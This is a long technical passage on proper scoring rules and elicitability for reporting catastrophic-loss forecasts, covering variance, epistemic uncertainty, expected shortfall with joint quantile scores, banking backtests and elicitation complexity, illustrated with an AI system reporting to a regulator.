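For a single yes-or-no catastrophe, the variance gives no information beyond the probability. If the event counts as 1 and its absence as 0, an event with probability p has variance p(1 − p). In the running example, the probability of a loss of at least $10 billion is 0.005, so the variance is 0.004975. Reporting the probability is therefore enough. The variance alone still fails the test, because it is 0 both for a system that is certain the event will happen and for one that is certain it won't. But if everyone agrees that the event is less likely than not, each variance corresponds to only one probability, so reporting either number is enough.

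Variance is also elicitable alone if the regulator can observe two independent losses from the same distribution. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues use the fact that half the squared difference between two such losses equals the variance on average. The regulator can therefore apply squared error to that quantity:

(v − ½(y₁ − y₂)²)².

Suppose two developers each deploy a system like the one in the running example, and the losses are independent. Half the squared difference between the losses is usually 0, because neither deployment causes a loss. With probability 0.00196, one loss is 100 and the other is 0, and half the squared difference is 5,000. That case accounts for 9.8 of the expected value of 10.39.

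Osband's test doesn't rule out eliciting variance from two independent outcomes, because its proof assumes that the expected penalty under a mixture is the average of the expected penalties under its parts. That assumption fails when the penalty depends on two outcomes. If two losses are both certain to be 0, or both certain to be 10, half their squared difference is 0. But if each loss is independently 0 or 10 with equal probability, they differ half the time, and half their squared difference is 25 on average.

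The two losses must be independent. Suppose both developers use the same model, and a shared flaw has a 50% chance of causing a loss of 10 in both deployments and otherwise causes no loss in either. The two losses then always match, so a system that knew this would report a variance of 0, even though each loss has a variance of 25. In such cases, the score elicits the average variance that would remain if the shared cause were known.

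For some other statistics, observing a second outcome can reduce the number of reports needed by much more. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues give the sum of the squared probabilities of all outcomes as an example. With one outcome, no score lets the regulator ask for less than the entire distribution, but with two independent outcomes, the regulator can ask for just the probability that they will match.

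Most data sets contain only one outcome per case. *Multi-Observation Regression* (2018) presents algorithms for using scores of this sort on such data. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues describe the basic idea, which is to treat the outcomes of similar cases as repeated draws from one distribution. How well that works for an AI system's losses would depend on how similar its deployments were.

### How sure the system is of its own probability

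Variance measures how spread out the possible losses are. A regulator may also want to know how firmly a system holds its forecast. One system might put the probability of a disaster at 1% because it has studied a long record of similar deployments. Another might also say 1%, but because it considers two theories equally likely, one implying a probability of 0% and the other 2%. Machine learning researchers use the term epistemic uncertainty for this lack of knowledge about the true probability. They use aleatoric uncertainty for the randomness that remains even when that probability is known.

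With one yes-or-no outcome, no score can separate these two systems. Both think that the disaster will happen with probability 0.01, so for any report r, however detailed, both expect a penalty of

0.01 · S(r, disaster) + 0.99 · S(r, no disaster).

If two forecasters are scored on one outcome and have the same predictive distribution for it, any report that is best for one is also best for the other. Frongillo, Chen and Kash (2014) prove the general result in *Elicitation for Aggregation* that anything a regulator can learn by scoring reports against one outcome is a function of the forecaster's predictive distribution for that outcome.

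The two systems differ in their predictions for two trials at the same unknown rate. The firm system assigns a probability of 0.01² = 0.0001 to both ending in disaster. The undecided system assigns 0 under one theory and 0.02² = 0.0004 under the other, or 0.0002 on average. The regulator can elicit this probability with a Brier score and subtract the square of the single-trial probability to get the variance of the system's belief about the rate. The variance is 0 for the firm system and 0.0001 for the undecided one, a standard deviation of one percentage point. The incentive to report truthfully is tiny, since an undecided system that reported 0.0001 instead of 0.0002 would raise its expected Brier penalty by only 0.00000001.

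Frongillo and colleagues wanted to know how much evidence each forecaster had seen so that they could combine forecasts. In their example, Bob says the chance of rain is 80% and Carol says 10%, but Bob has spent the day studying radar images and Carol has only glanced outside. Their mechanism works out how much evidence each forecaster has seen by asking for a probability and for the chance that two outcomes will match.

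Azrieli and colleagues prove that each further trial lets the regulator learn another moment of the belief (the average of a higher power of the unknown rate). If the belief has a smooth enough density, the regulator can use these moments to approximate it, with a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n trials.

They also show that a single outcome can be enough if it is a count. If everyone accepts that incidents arrive independently at a constant but unknown rate, the number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution, and one year's count can elicit the system's whole belief about the rate. A system that is sure the rate is one incident a year gives a year without incidents a probability of 0.37. A system that thinks rates of 0 and 2 are equally likely expects the same average number of incidents but gives a year without any a probability of 0.57. This method depends on the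 Poisson assumption. If one incident can trigger others, years without incidents are also more common for a given average, and the regulator can't tell clustering from doubt about the rate.

### Scores for second-order beliefs

Some machine learning systems report a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over the probability itself. Several popular methods train them to do so with one outcome per case. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) ask whether any score could make the honest second-order distribution the best report. They conclude that no strictly proper score seems to exist. For scores based on a single outcome, the tie between the firm and the undecided system already proves this. Both systems expect the same penalty for any given report, so they have the same best report, even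 though their honest reports would differ.

Their formal theorem makes a stronger claim, part of which is too strong. It states that two families of scores can't even be proper, meaning that honest reporting is sometimes worse than a lie. For yes-or-no events, the first family consists of scores (where lower is better) that are lower for some report than for another whatever happens, and the claim is right for these. The second consists of scores that change continuously with the report and are lower exactly when the report gives a higher average probability to the actual outcome. The claim fails for this family because the Brier score, applied to the average of the reported distribution, belongs to it and is proper. The proof needs a belief whose average probability is below a bound that depends on the belief. For this Brier score, the bound is always half that average probability, so no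 belief can satisfy the condition. This error doesn't affect the conclusion that no strictly proper score exists.

The result matters for evidential deep learning, whose training penalty usually averages an ordinary score over the reported second-order distribution. With the Brier score, that average equals the penalty for the mean probability plus the variance of the reported distribution. The undecided system therefore expects a penalty of 0.0100 if it honestly reports an even chance of 0% or 2%, and 0.0099 if it claims to be sure of 1%, so it does best by hiding its doubt. To counter this, developers add a term that penalizes reports for being far from a uniform distribution. But that term depends only on the report, so the firm system and the undecided one still have the same best report. How much doubt they express depends on the weight developers give the extra term.

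*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) interprets the result by Bengs and colleagues in much the same way, as a case where an agent's best prediction differs from its second-order belief. Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to the score comparing a distribution over probabilities with an outcome. It would need to compare that distribution with observed probabilities, but nobody observes those. They infer that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to start from a prior belief, which will influence the answer.

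Later work has looked for other standards. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) compares second-order predictions with a reference distribution, but warns that this reference depends on the model, loss function and training algorithm, and shouldn't count as the true epistemic uncertainty. The forecaster could instead report a range, such as 0% to 2%, but *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) cites an earlier proof that no strictly proper real-valued score exists for such reports either. For example, if the regulator announces that it will convert each range to its midpoint, a range of 0% to 2% earns the same score as a firm 1%. The paper investigates whether choosing the conversion rule at random could restore the incentive to report honestly.

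Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a test called epistemic calibration. A model passes if, among all cases given the same second-order distribution, the event happens as often as the mean of that distribution implies. A model would fail, for example, if disasters followed 3% of its "doubtful 1%" forecasts and 0.5% of its "firm 1%" forecasts. But a model could pass even if its stated doubts were made up, as long as the means were right. Hoarau's theorem points to this limit, since in a model that passes, the spread of the distribution carries no information about the outcome beyond the mean.

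Methods that use two outcomes per case can test the spread itself. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict pairs of independent answers to the same question, giving it one answer as input when it predicts the other. If the model's probabilities already match the true ones, the first answer doesn't change its prediction of the second. In the disaster example, the firm system would stay at 1% after seeing one disaster, while the undecided system would move to 2%. Multiplying the undecided system's original 1% by its one-point increase gives 0.0001, the variance found above. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model with calibrated forecasts of pairs also has calibrated estimates of this variance. On a set of ambiguous images labeled by many people, their method estimated the variance more accurately than several existing techniques.

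In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to any number of outcomes per case. In their example, a model gives a 50% probability that a patient needs a cast, based on an X-ray. If the scans are truly ambiguous, two independent doctors will disagree on about half of them. If each scan is clear to a doctor and only the model can't read it, the doctors will always agree. With only one opinion per scan, the two cases would look the same. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that a second outcome isn't always available, since a patient's health outcome, unlike a doctor's opinion, happens only once.

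## Expected shortfall and its pairing with a quantile

Suppose the AI system in the running example came to believe that its worst accident would cost $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, still with probability 0.001. Its 99% quantile would stay at $1 billion, but its expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 1% of cases, would rise from $14.5 billion to $1,004.5 billion.

A regulator worried about catastrophes would want a measure this sensitive to extreme losses. The 99% expectile is also sensitive to them and is elicitable on its own, but "the average loss in the worst 1% of cases" is much easier to explain. Some statisticians see the sensitivity as a fault, because one extreme data point can greatly change an estimate of expected shortfall. Emmer and colleagues reply that extreme values in finance and insurance are usually real events, not measurement errors, and that insurers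 may record large claims more accurately than small ones.

More seriously, expected shortfall has no strictly consistent score of its own. Asking for the 99% quantile as well and scoring the two numbers together solves this problem.

### Why expected shortfall fails alone

Suppose one system is certain of a $10 billion loss, and another sees a 0.0001 chance of a $1 trillion loss and otherwise expects no loss. Both have an expected shortfall of $10 billion over the worst 1% of cases. For the second system, the $1 trillion loss makes up one hundredth of those cases, and the rest have no loss.

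Now take a third system that thinks each of the other two is equally likely to be right. It gives probability 0.00005 to a loss of 1,000 and 0.5 to a loss of 10, so its expected shortfall is

(1,000 × 0.00005 + 10 × 0.00995) / 0.01 = 14.95.

The level set isn't convex, so expected shortfall fails the same test as variance.

The mixture has a higher value because losses of 10 replace the zeros in the worst 1%. This happens because the first two systems have different 99% quantiles, 10 and 0. If two beliefs share a 99% quantile, the expected shortfall of their mixture is the average of their expected shortfalls. So a score for expected shortfall lacks one piece of information, the quantile.

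### A score for the pair

Let v be the reported 99% quantile, e the reported expected shortfall and y the actual loss. The regulator first computes

h = v + max(y − v, 0) / 0.01.

You can think of h as the cost of holding a reserve of v when every dollar of loss beyond the reserve costs $100. It equals 100 times the pinball loss, plus the actual loss, which the report can't change. Its expected value is therefore lowest when v is the 99% quantile.

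The lowest expected value of h is the expected shortfall. When v is the true quantile, every loss in the worst 1% of cases equals v plus some excess, which may be zero, and no other loss has any excess. Averaging over the worst 1% gives v plus the expected excess divided by 0.01. Rockafellar and Uryasev published this formula for expected shortfall in 2000. In the running example, the expected value of h is 15.5 for a report of 0, 14.5 for the honest report of 1, and 19 for a report of 10.

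Scoring e by its squared distance from h fails for much the same reason as the natural-looking score for the variance did. The system's choice of v affects h, so it can pick a v that makes h easy to predict. If it reports a quantile of 100, h is 100 whatever happens, and by also reporting an expected shortfall of 100 it can expect no penalty. The honest pair has an expected penalty of about 101,000. Adding the pinball loss for v wouldn't help, because the false quantile raises that loss by less than 1.

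A score that works, for positive e, is

ln e + h/e.

The expected score is ln e + H/e, where H is the expected value of h. Only the average of h matters, so the system gains nothing by making h predictable. For a given v, the derivative with respect to e is (e − H)/e², which is negative when e is below H and positive when e is above it, so the best e is H. The expected score is then ln H + 1. This is lowest when H is lowest, which happens when the system reports the true quantile. H then equals the expected shortfall, so the best e is the expected shortfall.

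| Reported quantile and expected shortfall | Expected h | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 14.5 (honest) | 14.5 | 3.67 |
| 1 and 5 | 14.5 | 4.51 |
| 0 and 15.5 | 15.5 | 3.74 |
| 10 and 19 | 19 | 3.94 |
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 5.61 |

In the last three rows, the system reports a false quantile and then the best expected shortfall to go with it. Each of these expected shortfalls is too high, and in general they are never too low, because H is never below the true expected shortfall. So if the system misstated its quantile for some outside reason, its best report of expected shortfall would err on the cautious side. By contrast, a system that misstates its mean does best by understating its variance.

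The penalty for a wrong e depends only on the ratio of e to H. Reporting half the right value adds 0.31 to the expected score, while reporting double adds 0.19, so understating the risk is penalized more than overstating it by the same factor. Switching from billions to millions adds the same constant to every score, so comparisons don't change. Partly for this reason, Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, use the same score, apart from its scale and a constant. They also cite evidence from volatility forecasts that scores with this property are the best at distinguishing between forecasters.

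If the system is certain that there will be no loss, its expected shortfall is 0, and the score keeps falling without limit as e gets smaller. Adding a fixed amount, such as 1, to both e and h solves this. If the mean loss is infinite, the expected shortfall is too, and changing the score doesn't fix this. The tie between quantiles from 10 to 100 at the 99.9% level also remains, but the best report of expected shortfall is 100 whichever of them the system reports, so the tie affects only the quantile, which the regulator cares less about.

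### The family of joint scores

The logarithm is only one choice. Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2015 that the pair is jointly elicitable and worked out the general form of its scores. For losses, the part that involves e is

G(e) + G′(e)(h − e),

where G is a curve that always rises but gets flatter as it goes. The regulator can add any consistent score for the quantile to this, or leave it out. Setting G(e) = ln e gives the score above, minus 1.

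On a graph of the curve, the formula gives the height, at the point h, of the straight line that touches the curve at e. Averaging over outcomes gives the height of that line at H. Since the curve bends downwards, the line lies above it everywhere except where they touch, so the system gets the lowest average score for a given H only by reporting e = H. That score is the height of the curve at H. Since the curve rises, a lower H gives a lower score, so the system also has a reason to report the true quantile, which minimizes H.

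Fissler and Ziegel show that, under regularity conditions, every strictly consistent score for the pair has this form. None of these scores splits into a part that depends only on the quantile and a part that depends only on the expected shortfall. That contradicted a proposition in Osband's 1985 thesis. It also disproved a conjecture by Frongillo and Kash that, in general, a set containing a statistic that isn't elicitable alone can be jointly elicitable only if the set is a relabelling of elicitable statistics, as the mean and variance are.

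The risk researchers Acerbi and Székely had already proposed a joint score in 2014. It works only if expected shortfall is less than some multiple of the quantile, and the regulator has to choose the multiple in advance. Their argument showed only that the honest pair scores better than nearby reports, but Fissler and Ziegel's theorem later confirmed that it scores better than all others. The restriction may be tolerable for an ordinary portfolio, but it is a serious weakness for catastrophic risks. The ratio of expected shortfall to the quantile is 14.5 in the running example and would be 1,004.5 if the largest loss were 10,000. If the system assigned a probability of 0.995 to there being no loss, its quantile would be 0 and no multiple would be large enough.

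### Getting the quantile first

A regulator can also elicit the quantile first, treat it as fixed, and then elicit the average loss beyond it, instead of scoring the two numbers together. Emmer and colleagues introduced the term "conditionally elicitable" for statistics that allow this kind of procedure. Their first step uses the pinball loss, and their second uses squared error on the losses that reach the quantile. The second step therefore elicits the fixed-threshold average from an earlier section, with the quantile as the threshold.

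The proof assumes a continuous distribution, in which exactly 1% of cases lie beyond the 99% quantile. In the running example, a loss of at least 1 has probability 2%, so the second step would give 7.75 instead of 14.5. The regulator can fix this by scoring e by its squared error against h once v is settled. This elicits the expected value of h, which is 14.5 when v is 1.

The two steps are safe only if whoever supplies the quantile doesn't profit from the second step. A system that supplied both numbers and knew about the second step in advance would report a quantile of 100, for the reason given above. The regulator could take the quantile from a different forecaster, but if that forecaster got it wrong, the second step would still give too high a number. Emmer and colleagues see the main benefit as practical, because a bank can validate the two parts of a complicated forecast separately.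 They warn that doing so doesn't necessarily identify the best forecasting model.

They also suggest avoiding the problem by replacing expected shortfall with an average of four quantiles, which at the 99% level would be the 99%, 99.25%, 99.5% and 99.75% quantiles. This may be a reasonable approximation for a smooth distribution, but it is a poor one for rare disasters. In the running example the four quantiles are 1, 1, 1 and 10, so the average is 3.25. It would still be 3.25 if the largest loss were 10,000, so the approximation loses the sensitivity to extreme losses that made expected shortfall attractive.

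### Checking a model and comparing two models

The lack of a score led to a practical dispute because bank regulators were planning to base capital requirements on expected shortfall. Weber's 2006 results on which risk measures have convex level sets rule out a strictly consistent score for expected shortfall. According to *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (Kratz, Lok and McNeil, 2016), Gneiting suggested in 2011 that the lack of a score called into question both the use of expected shortfall and the ability to backtest it by comparing a bank's past forecasts with its actual losses. *Cutting Edge introduction*, in the trade magazine Risk, reported critics' complaints that expected shortfall was hard to backtest for this reason and demanding to compute.

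Acerbi and Székely replied in 2014 that checking whether a model is correct doesn't require elicitability. Suppose a bank reports a 99% quantile and an expected shortfall every day. If both are right, losses exceed the quantile on 1% of days, and h − e averages zero over time. A regulator can test whether the actual figures differ from these by more than chance would explain, without scoring anything. McNeil and Frey had proposed such a test in 2000, long before the dispute. It checks whether, on days when the loss exceeds the quantile, the difference between the loss and the forecast expected shortfall averages zero. Nolde and Ziegel show that many of the usual backtests are closely related to this general approach.

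Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, agree with Acerbi and Székely about checking a model, but they argue that regulators also need to compare models. Under the rules then in preparation, a bank whose own model failed would fall back on a standard method set by the regulator. The standard method might fail the same test, or forecast worse than the model it replaced. To find out, the regulator has to compare the two using a strictly consistent score. With the joint score, it can average each method's penalties over the same days and test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

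Fissler and colleagues propose sorting the results into three zones. The bank's model is green if it scores significantly better than the standard method, red if it scores significantly worse, and yellow if the difference isn't significant. Requiring a green result would put the burden of proof on the bank. They compare this to the rules for new medicines, where a company has to show in trials that its drug works.

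A simulation by Fissler and colleagues shows what a check can miss. Each day, a random number sets the average return on an asset, and the actual return varies around that average. An informed forecaster knows the day's average, while a simplistic one knows only how returns are distributed over all days and so gives the same forecast every day. They simulated 250 days, about a year of trading, and repeated this 10,000 times.

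In the first scenario, the bank's model is informed and the standard method is simplistic. All four tests gave similar results. A traditional check of the 99% quantile rated the bank's model green in 89.35% of runs, and a check of expected shortfall at the 97.5% level did so in 93.62%. The comparison based on the joint score rated it green in 87.22% of runs and yellow in the rest.

The second scenario swaps the roles, so the bank uses the simplistic model although a better one is available. Fissler and colleagues report that the traditional checks wrongly accept it. For the quantile, this happens because the simplistic forecast is correct over all days, so returns fall beyond it on 1% of days, independently from one day to the next, as they do with the informed forecast. A test that only counts these days must therefore pass the simplistic model about 89% of the time as well. The comparison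 does distinguish the two models, because swapping the forecasters only reverses the sign of the difference between their scores. The simplistic model must therefore land in the red zone about as often as the informed one landed in the green zone, or around 87% of the time.

The simulation is deliberately simple, but Nolde and Ziegel found something similar when they simulated more realistic returns, with heavy, lopsided tails, and tested several forecasting methods on 5,000 days. Two methods started from the wrong distribution of daily shocks, yet losses exceeded their 99% quantile forecasts on almost exactly 1% of days. So a model can have the right number of exceptions without being the best available.

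By 2016, Kratz and colleagues saw a consensus emerging that checking forecasts and comparing them are different problems, and that there are reasonable ways to check expected shortfall. The two sides of the debate had in effect been answering different questions. For a regulator that wants to reward accurate forecasts, the relevant problem is comparison, because a forecaster that only has to pass a check has no reason to improve once it can pass.

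### What banking rules use

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, adopted expected shortfall in its 2016 rules for trading risks. The rules base capital on the 97.5% expected shortfall of ten-day losses instead of the 99% quantile. Nolde and Ziegel explain that the Committee chose 97.5% because this expected shortfall roughly equals the 99% quantile when losses are normally distributed. The two can differ widely for rare disasters. In the running example, the 97.5% expected shortfall is 6.2 and the 99% quantile is 1.

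The backtests changed less. Kratz and colleagues note that they would still rest largely on counting the days when losses exceed the 99% quantile, though now for individual trading desks as well as for the whole bank. So the rules use expected shortfall to set capital but mostly test the quantile. A model could estimate the quantile correctly and still badly understate the losses beyond it. The rules also tell banks to consider more advanced tests, including tests of several quantiles or of the quantile together with expected shortfall.

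Kratz and colleagues propose a test of the first kind, based on approximating expected shortfall by several quantiles. The test counts how many of the reported quantiles each day's loss exceeded and compares these counts with what the model implies. In their simulations, tests with four or more quantiles were much better at detecting faulty models than the usual one-quantile test. Like the four-quantile average, these tests ignore how far a loss goes beyond the highest quantile.

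For insurers, Kratz and colleagues report that the European Union's Solvency II rules use the 99.5% quantile of annual losses, while the Swiss Solvency Test uses the 99% expected shortfall of annual losses, the same statistic as in the running example.

### Estimating expected shortfall from data

Statisticians use the same scores to fit models. Expected shortfall regression estimates how the average of the worst outcomes depends on known characteristics. *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (Li, Zhang and He, 2026) applies it to differences in low birth weight between ethnic groups, where the lightest babies are of more concern than the average baby.

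One way to fit a model of the quantile and the expected shortfall together is to minimize their joint score over the data. Li and colleagues point out that this is hard to compute because the score is neither smooth nor convex, so a search can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Their own method minimizes a convex function instead, but that function depends on the expected shortfall at other levels, which they have to estimate first. A regulator couldn't compute it from a report and an outcome alone, so it isn't a score in the sense used here and doesn't contradict the impossibility result.

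Another approach is to fit the quantile first. *Expected Shortfall Model Averaging* (Wu, Zhang and Zeng, 2026) combines several models' quantile forecasts, uses the result to compute h for each observation (with the signs reversed, since the paper studies low returns), and then fits expected shortfall to h by squared error. In simulations and tests on US stock returns and economic growth, this method forecast more accurately than an existing one based on the joint score. Squared error is safe here because the program fixes the quantile before the second step, whereas a strategic forecaster that reported both numbers could adjust the quantile.

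The joint score also appears in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI agent by trial and error. Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, trained agents to limit the risk of having sold an option on four bank stocks by trading the stocks every day for a year. One neural network, the actor, chooses the trades. Other networks, together called the critic, estimate the agent's own tail risk each day as a quantile and the amount by which expected shortfall exceeds it. Training adjusts the critic to lower the joint score, and the actor then learns to make trades that reduce the estimated risk.

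Each day, the critic tries to estimate the expected shortfall of the sum of the next day's cost and the next day's risk estimate. Calculating this directly would require a new set of simulations within every simulated day. The joint score lets the critic learn from one simulated next day at a time, just as a regulator can score a forecast against one actual loss.

Zhang and Godin tried six choices of the curve G. In theory all six have the same best report, but in practice the results differed. At the 95% level, the critic trained with a logarithmic curve estimated the risk at 137, while a slower method based on nested simulations estimated the risk of the same trading strategy at 150. With a curve that levels off towards a fixed limit, the critic's estimate was 108 and the slower method's was 154, which made the critic's estimate almost a third too low. Zhang and Godin attribute this to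 the weak signal that such a curve gives about very large losses. Training also became unstable or failed without regular shifts that kept the critic's estimates in a range where the score is strongly curved.

The better choice of curve depended on the training level. After training at the 95% level, the agent with the logarithmic curve lost an average of 4.89 in the worst 5% of test runs, compared with 5.32 for the agent with the levelling curve. After training at the 99% level, the agent with the logarithmic curve lost more, 8.92 compared with 7.13. Zhang and Godin suggest that few training examples reach that far into the tail, so each one has too large an effect on a critic with the logarithmic score.

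## How many reports a statistic needs, and why the worst case cannot be elicited

The regulator can use a strictly proper rule to elicit the whole predictive distribution and compute any statistic from it, so it may seem unnecessary to focus on single numbers and pairs. Frongillo and Kash respond by working out how few numbers are enough for a given statistic. Its elicitation complexity is the smallest number of jointly elicitable reports that determine its value.

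The variance and expected shortfall each need two reports. No finite number of well-behaved reports is enough for the worst possible loss or the heaviness of the tail, and even reporting the whole distribution helps much less than the objection implies.

### Counting reports

If only n losses are possible, n − 1 probabilities, like the three in the running example, are always enough. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) calls this kind of bound trivial because it holds for every statistic, elicitable or not.

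A statistic can have a complexity of 1 without being elicitable. Suppose the regulator wants to know how far the mean loss is from a budget of $1 billion, in either direction. The distance is $1 billion both for a system that is certain of no loss and for one that is certain of a $2 billion loss. An even mixture of their beliefs has a distance of 0, so the level sets aren't convex and no strictly consistent score exists. But the regulator can ask for the mean and calculate the distance from it.

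The definition needs a further restriction, because a single number can hold any amount of information. In the running example, the probabilities of losses of 1, 10 and 100 are 0.015, 0.004 and 0.001. The system could take the first decimal of each, then the second, then the third, and report 0.000100541. The regulator would unpack the three probabilities and apply the Brier score, so the system would get its best expected score only by encoding the probabilities it believes. Frongillo and Kash show that one real number can encode the entire distribution even when losses can take any value. Without a restriction, every statistic would therefore have a complexity of 1. Such a report is also very fragile, since rounding it to four decimal places would reduce the probabilities of losing 10 and 100 to zero.

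Frongillo and Kash rule out such codes by allowing only identifiable reports. A report of k numbers is identifiable if the beliefs for which it is honest are exactly the solutions to k equations, each linear in the probabilities. The mean qualifies because the beliefs with mean x are exactly those that satisfy one linear equation, expected loss equals x. The code doesn't qualify because only one distribution has the code 0.000100541, and one linear equation can't determine three unknown probabilities.

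The number of reports needed can depend on which restriction they must meet. For example, the regulator might want the probability of the most likely loss, which is 0.98 in the running example. Under a slightly looser version of Frongillo and Kash's rule, the regulator needs only two reports, the most likely loss and its probability. If every report has to be elicitable alone, as Lambert, Pennock and Shoham required in 2008, the regulator needs all three probabilities.

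The table gives the number of identifiable reports each statistic needs when losses can take any value and the system might hold any of a wide range of beliefs.

| Statistic | Fewest reports | Reports that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or quantile | 1 | The statistic itself |
| Variance | 2 | Mean loss and mean squared loss |
| Expected shortfall | 2 | Expected shortfall and the quantile |
| Weighted average of k expected shortfalls | k + 1 | The average and the k quantiles |
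| Skewness | 3 | Means of the loss, its square and its cube |
| Kurtosis | 4 | The same three and the mean fourth power |
| Shannon entropy | No finite number | The whole distribution |

A regulator might use a weighted average of expected shortfalls to emphasize the most extreme cases. In the running example, the expected shortfall is 14.5 for the worst 1% and 100 for the worst 0.1%, so their equally weighted average is 57.25. Fissler and Ziegel showed that k + 1 reports are enough for a weighted average of k expected shortfalls, and Frongillo and Kash proved that this is the minimum.

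Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and people often use kurtosis as a rough measure of how heavy its tails are. Jia (2026), in *An Unbounded Gap Between Identification and Identifiable Elicitation*, proved that skewness needs three reports and kurtosis needs four. Jia also proved that the average nth power of the distance from the mean needs n reports, as Frongillo and Kash had conjectured in 2015, even though two equations are always enough to identify this average together with the mean. With enough outcomes, a regulator could therefore check a reported mean and average fourth power using two averages, but rewarding an honest answer about the fourth power takes four reports. Jia's result applies to scores that use one outcome at a time.

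Shannon entropy, a measure of overall uncertainty, is at the other extreme. It is the lowest expected log score a forecaster can reach, and Frongillo and Kash show that eliciting it takes as many reports as eliciting the distribution itself.

### The cost of the best decision

Several of these counts follow from one rule. Suppose a decision-maker must choose an action before the loss is known, and the cost of each action depends on the loss. Frongillo and Kash show that a regulator can elicit the lowest expected cost together with the action that achieves it.

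For instance, let the developer in the running example have the option of paying $50 million for a containment system that limits any loss to $10 billion. Without it, the expected cost is the mean loss, 0.155. With it, the expected cost is 0.05 + 1 × 0.015 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.115, so the best action is to pay. The regulator asks the AI system for an action and its expected cost r, and charges

ln r + c/r,

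where c is what the chosen action actually turns out to cost. The honest answer, "pay, 0.115", has an expected score of −1.16. Recommending against containment with an honest cost of 0.155 gives −0.86, and recommending containment but claiming that it will cost only 0.05 gives −0.70.

The formula is the joint score for expected shortfall with a different cost in place of h. For expected shortfall, the action is choosing a reserve, and every dollar of loss beyond the reserve costs $100. For variance, the action is guessing the loss, and the cost is the squared error. So ln v + (y − m)²/v is a strictly consistent score for the mean m and the variance v, as long as the variance is above zero. Like the natural-looking score in the section on variance, it compares the reported variance with the squared distance from the reported mean, but it doesn't reward a false mean. In the running example,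 the honest pair has an expected score of 3.3, and the pair that beat it earlier (47 and 2,215) has a worse score of 8.7.

The lowest expected loss usually can't be elicited on its own. If two beliefs call for different actions, a system that is unsure which belief is right still has to choose one action, and that action is wrong for at least one of them. Its lowest expected loss is therefore higher than the average of the lowest expected losses under the two beliefs. This means the level sets aren't convex, as they would have to be for a single report to elicit the statistic.

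If choosing the action takes k numbers, the regulator needs at most k + 1 reports, and k are enough when the action alone determines the lowest expected score. For example, with the score x² − 2xy, the best report is the mean m and the lowest expected score is −m², so the mean is enough.

### Why the worst case is different

The system in the running example has a worst case of 100. If we mix its beliefs with those of a system that is certain of a loss of 10,000, the worst case of the mixture is 10,000, even if the second system has a weight of only one in a trillion. Brehmer and Strokorb call a statistic a max-functional if its value for any mixture of two distributions is the larger of its values for the two.

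Another max-functional is the tail index, which measures how slowly the probabilities of very large losses shrink. If the probability of a loss above x falls in proportion to x^(−1/γ) for large x, the tail index is γ. With γ = 1/2, doubling the loss divides its probability by four, and with γ = 1 it only halves it. In a mixture, the slower decline always wins in the end. Suppose a system gives a weight of one in a million to a distribution in which the probability of a loss above x is 1/x, and the remaining weight to one in which it is 1/x². Beyond x = 1,000,000 the heavier tail contributes more, so the mixture has a tail index of 1. (Some writers use the reciprocal, for which the smaller value wins. The results are the same.)

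The extreme value index extends this idea to lighter tails. When the largest of many independent losses is suitably rescaled, its distribution approaches a shape that the index describes. For power-law tails, the index is positive and equals γ. It is zero for tails like those of the normal distribution and negative for many tails that end at a fixed limit. Brehmer and Strokorb show that the index is a max-functional among power-law tails. They also prove that any number that ranks distributions by tail heaviness must be a max-functional, so a different index wouldn't avoid the problem.

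Max-functionals pass Osband's test, since mixing two beliefs with the same worst case leaves the worst case unchanged. They fail the second test from the section on variance, because a mixture of two beliefs always has the worst case of one of them. Suppose that under some score, the system in the running example expects a penalty lower by a if it reports 100 instead of 10,000, and the system that is certain of a loss of 10,000 expects a penalty lower by b if it reports 10,000 instead of 100. A third system that gives the second one's belief a weight of λ would gain

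λb − (1 − λ)a

by reporting 10,000 instead of 100. For small enough λ this is negative, so the third system does better by reporting 100, even though its worst case is 10,000. The regulator can make b a million times as large as a, but a system that gives the extreme loss less than about one chance in a million will still leave it out.

### Why more reports don't help

Expected shortfall also cannot be elicited alone, but it can be elicited together with a quantile. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no such addition works for the worst case. They allow the regulator to ask for any finite list of statistics that meets three conditions. Each statistic must be elicitable alone, each must change continuously as one belief gradually gives way to another, and the reports must be able to vary independently within some range, however narrow. Lists of quantiles, means or expectiles normally qualify.

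Suppose the regulator could compute the worst case from such a list. Take two beliefs that agree on every report except the mean, which is 0.1 for one and 0.2 for the other. Gradually mixing them moves the mean through every value in between and leaves the other reports unchanged. All these mixtures have the same worst case, so the regulator's formula must give the same answer for all those means. Repeating this for each report shows that the formula gives a single answer, W, throughout the range. Now take any belief with a worst case above W and mix a tiny amount of it into a belief whose reports lie within that range. The reports barely change, so the formula still gives W, but the true worst case is higher.

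The only exception is when W is the largest worst case that anyone could believe in. There is no largest value, and the complexity is therefore infinite, when losses have no limit or can come arbitrarily close to a limit that nobody thinks they can reach. The same proof covers the tail index. Brehmer and Strokorb add that a statistic with infinite complexity can't be elicited jointly with a qualifying list, or even conditionally, when the list's values are already known. Their theorem doesn't cover lists that include expected shortfall, which isn't elicitable alone, but they expect that a more technical argument could relax this condition.

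In the running example, this workaround works but is not much use. If everyone agrees that only losses of 0, 1, 10 and 100 are possible, three probabilities determine the worst case. The worst case is 100 whenever the probability of losing 100 is above zero, even if it is one in a trillion.

### Reporting the whole distribution

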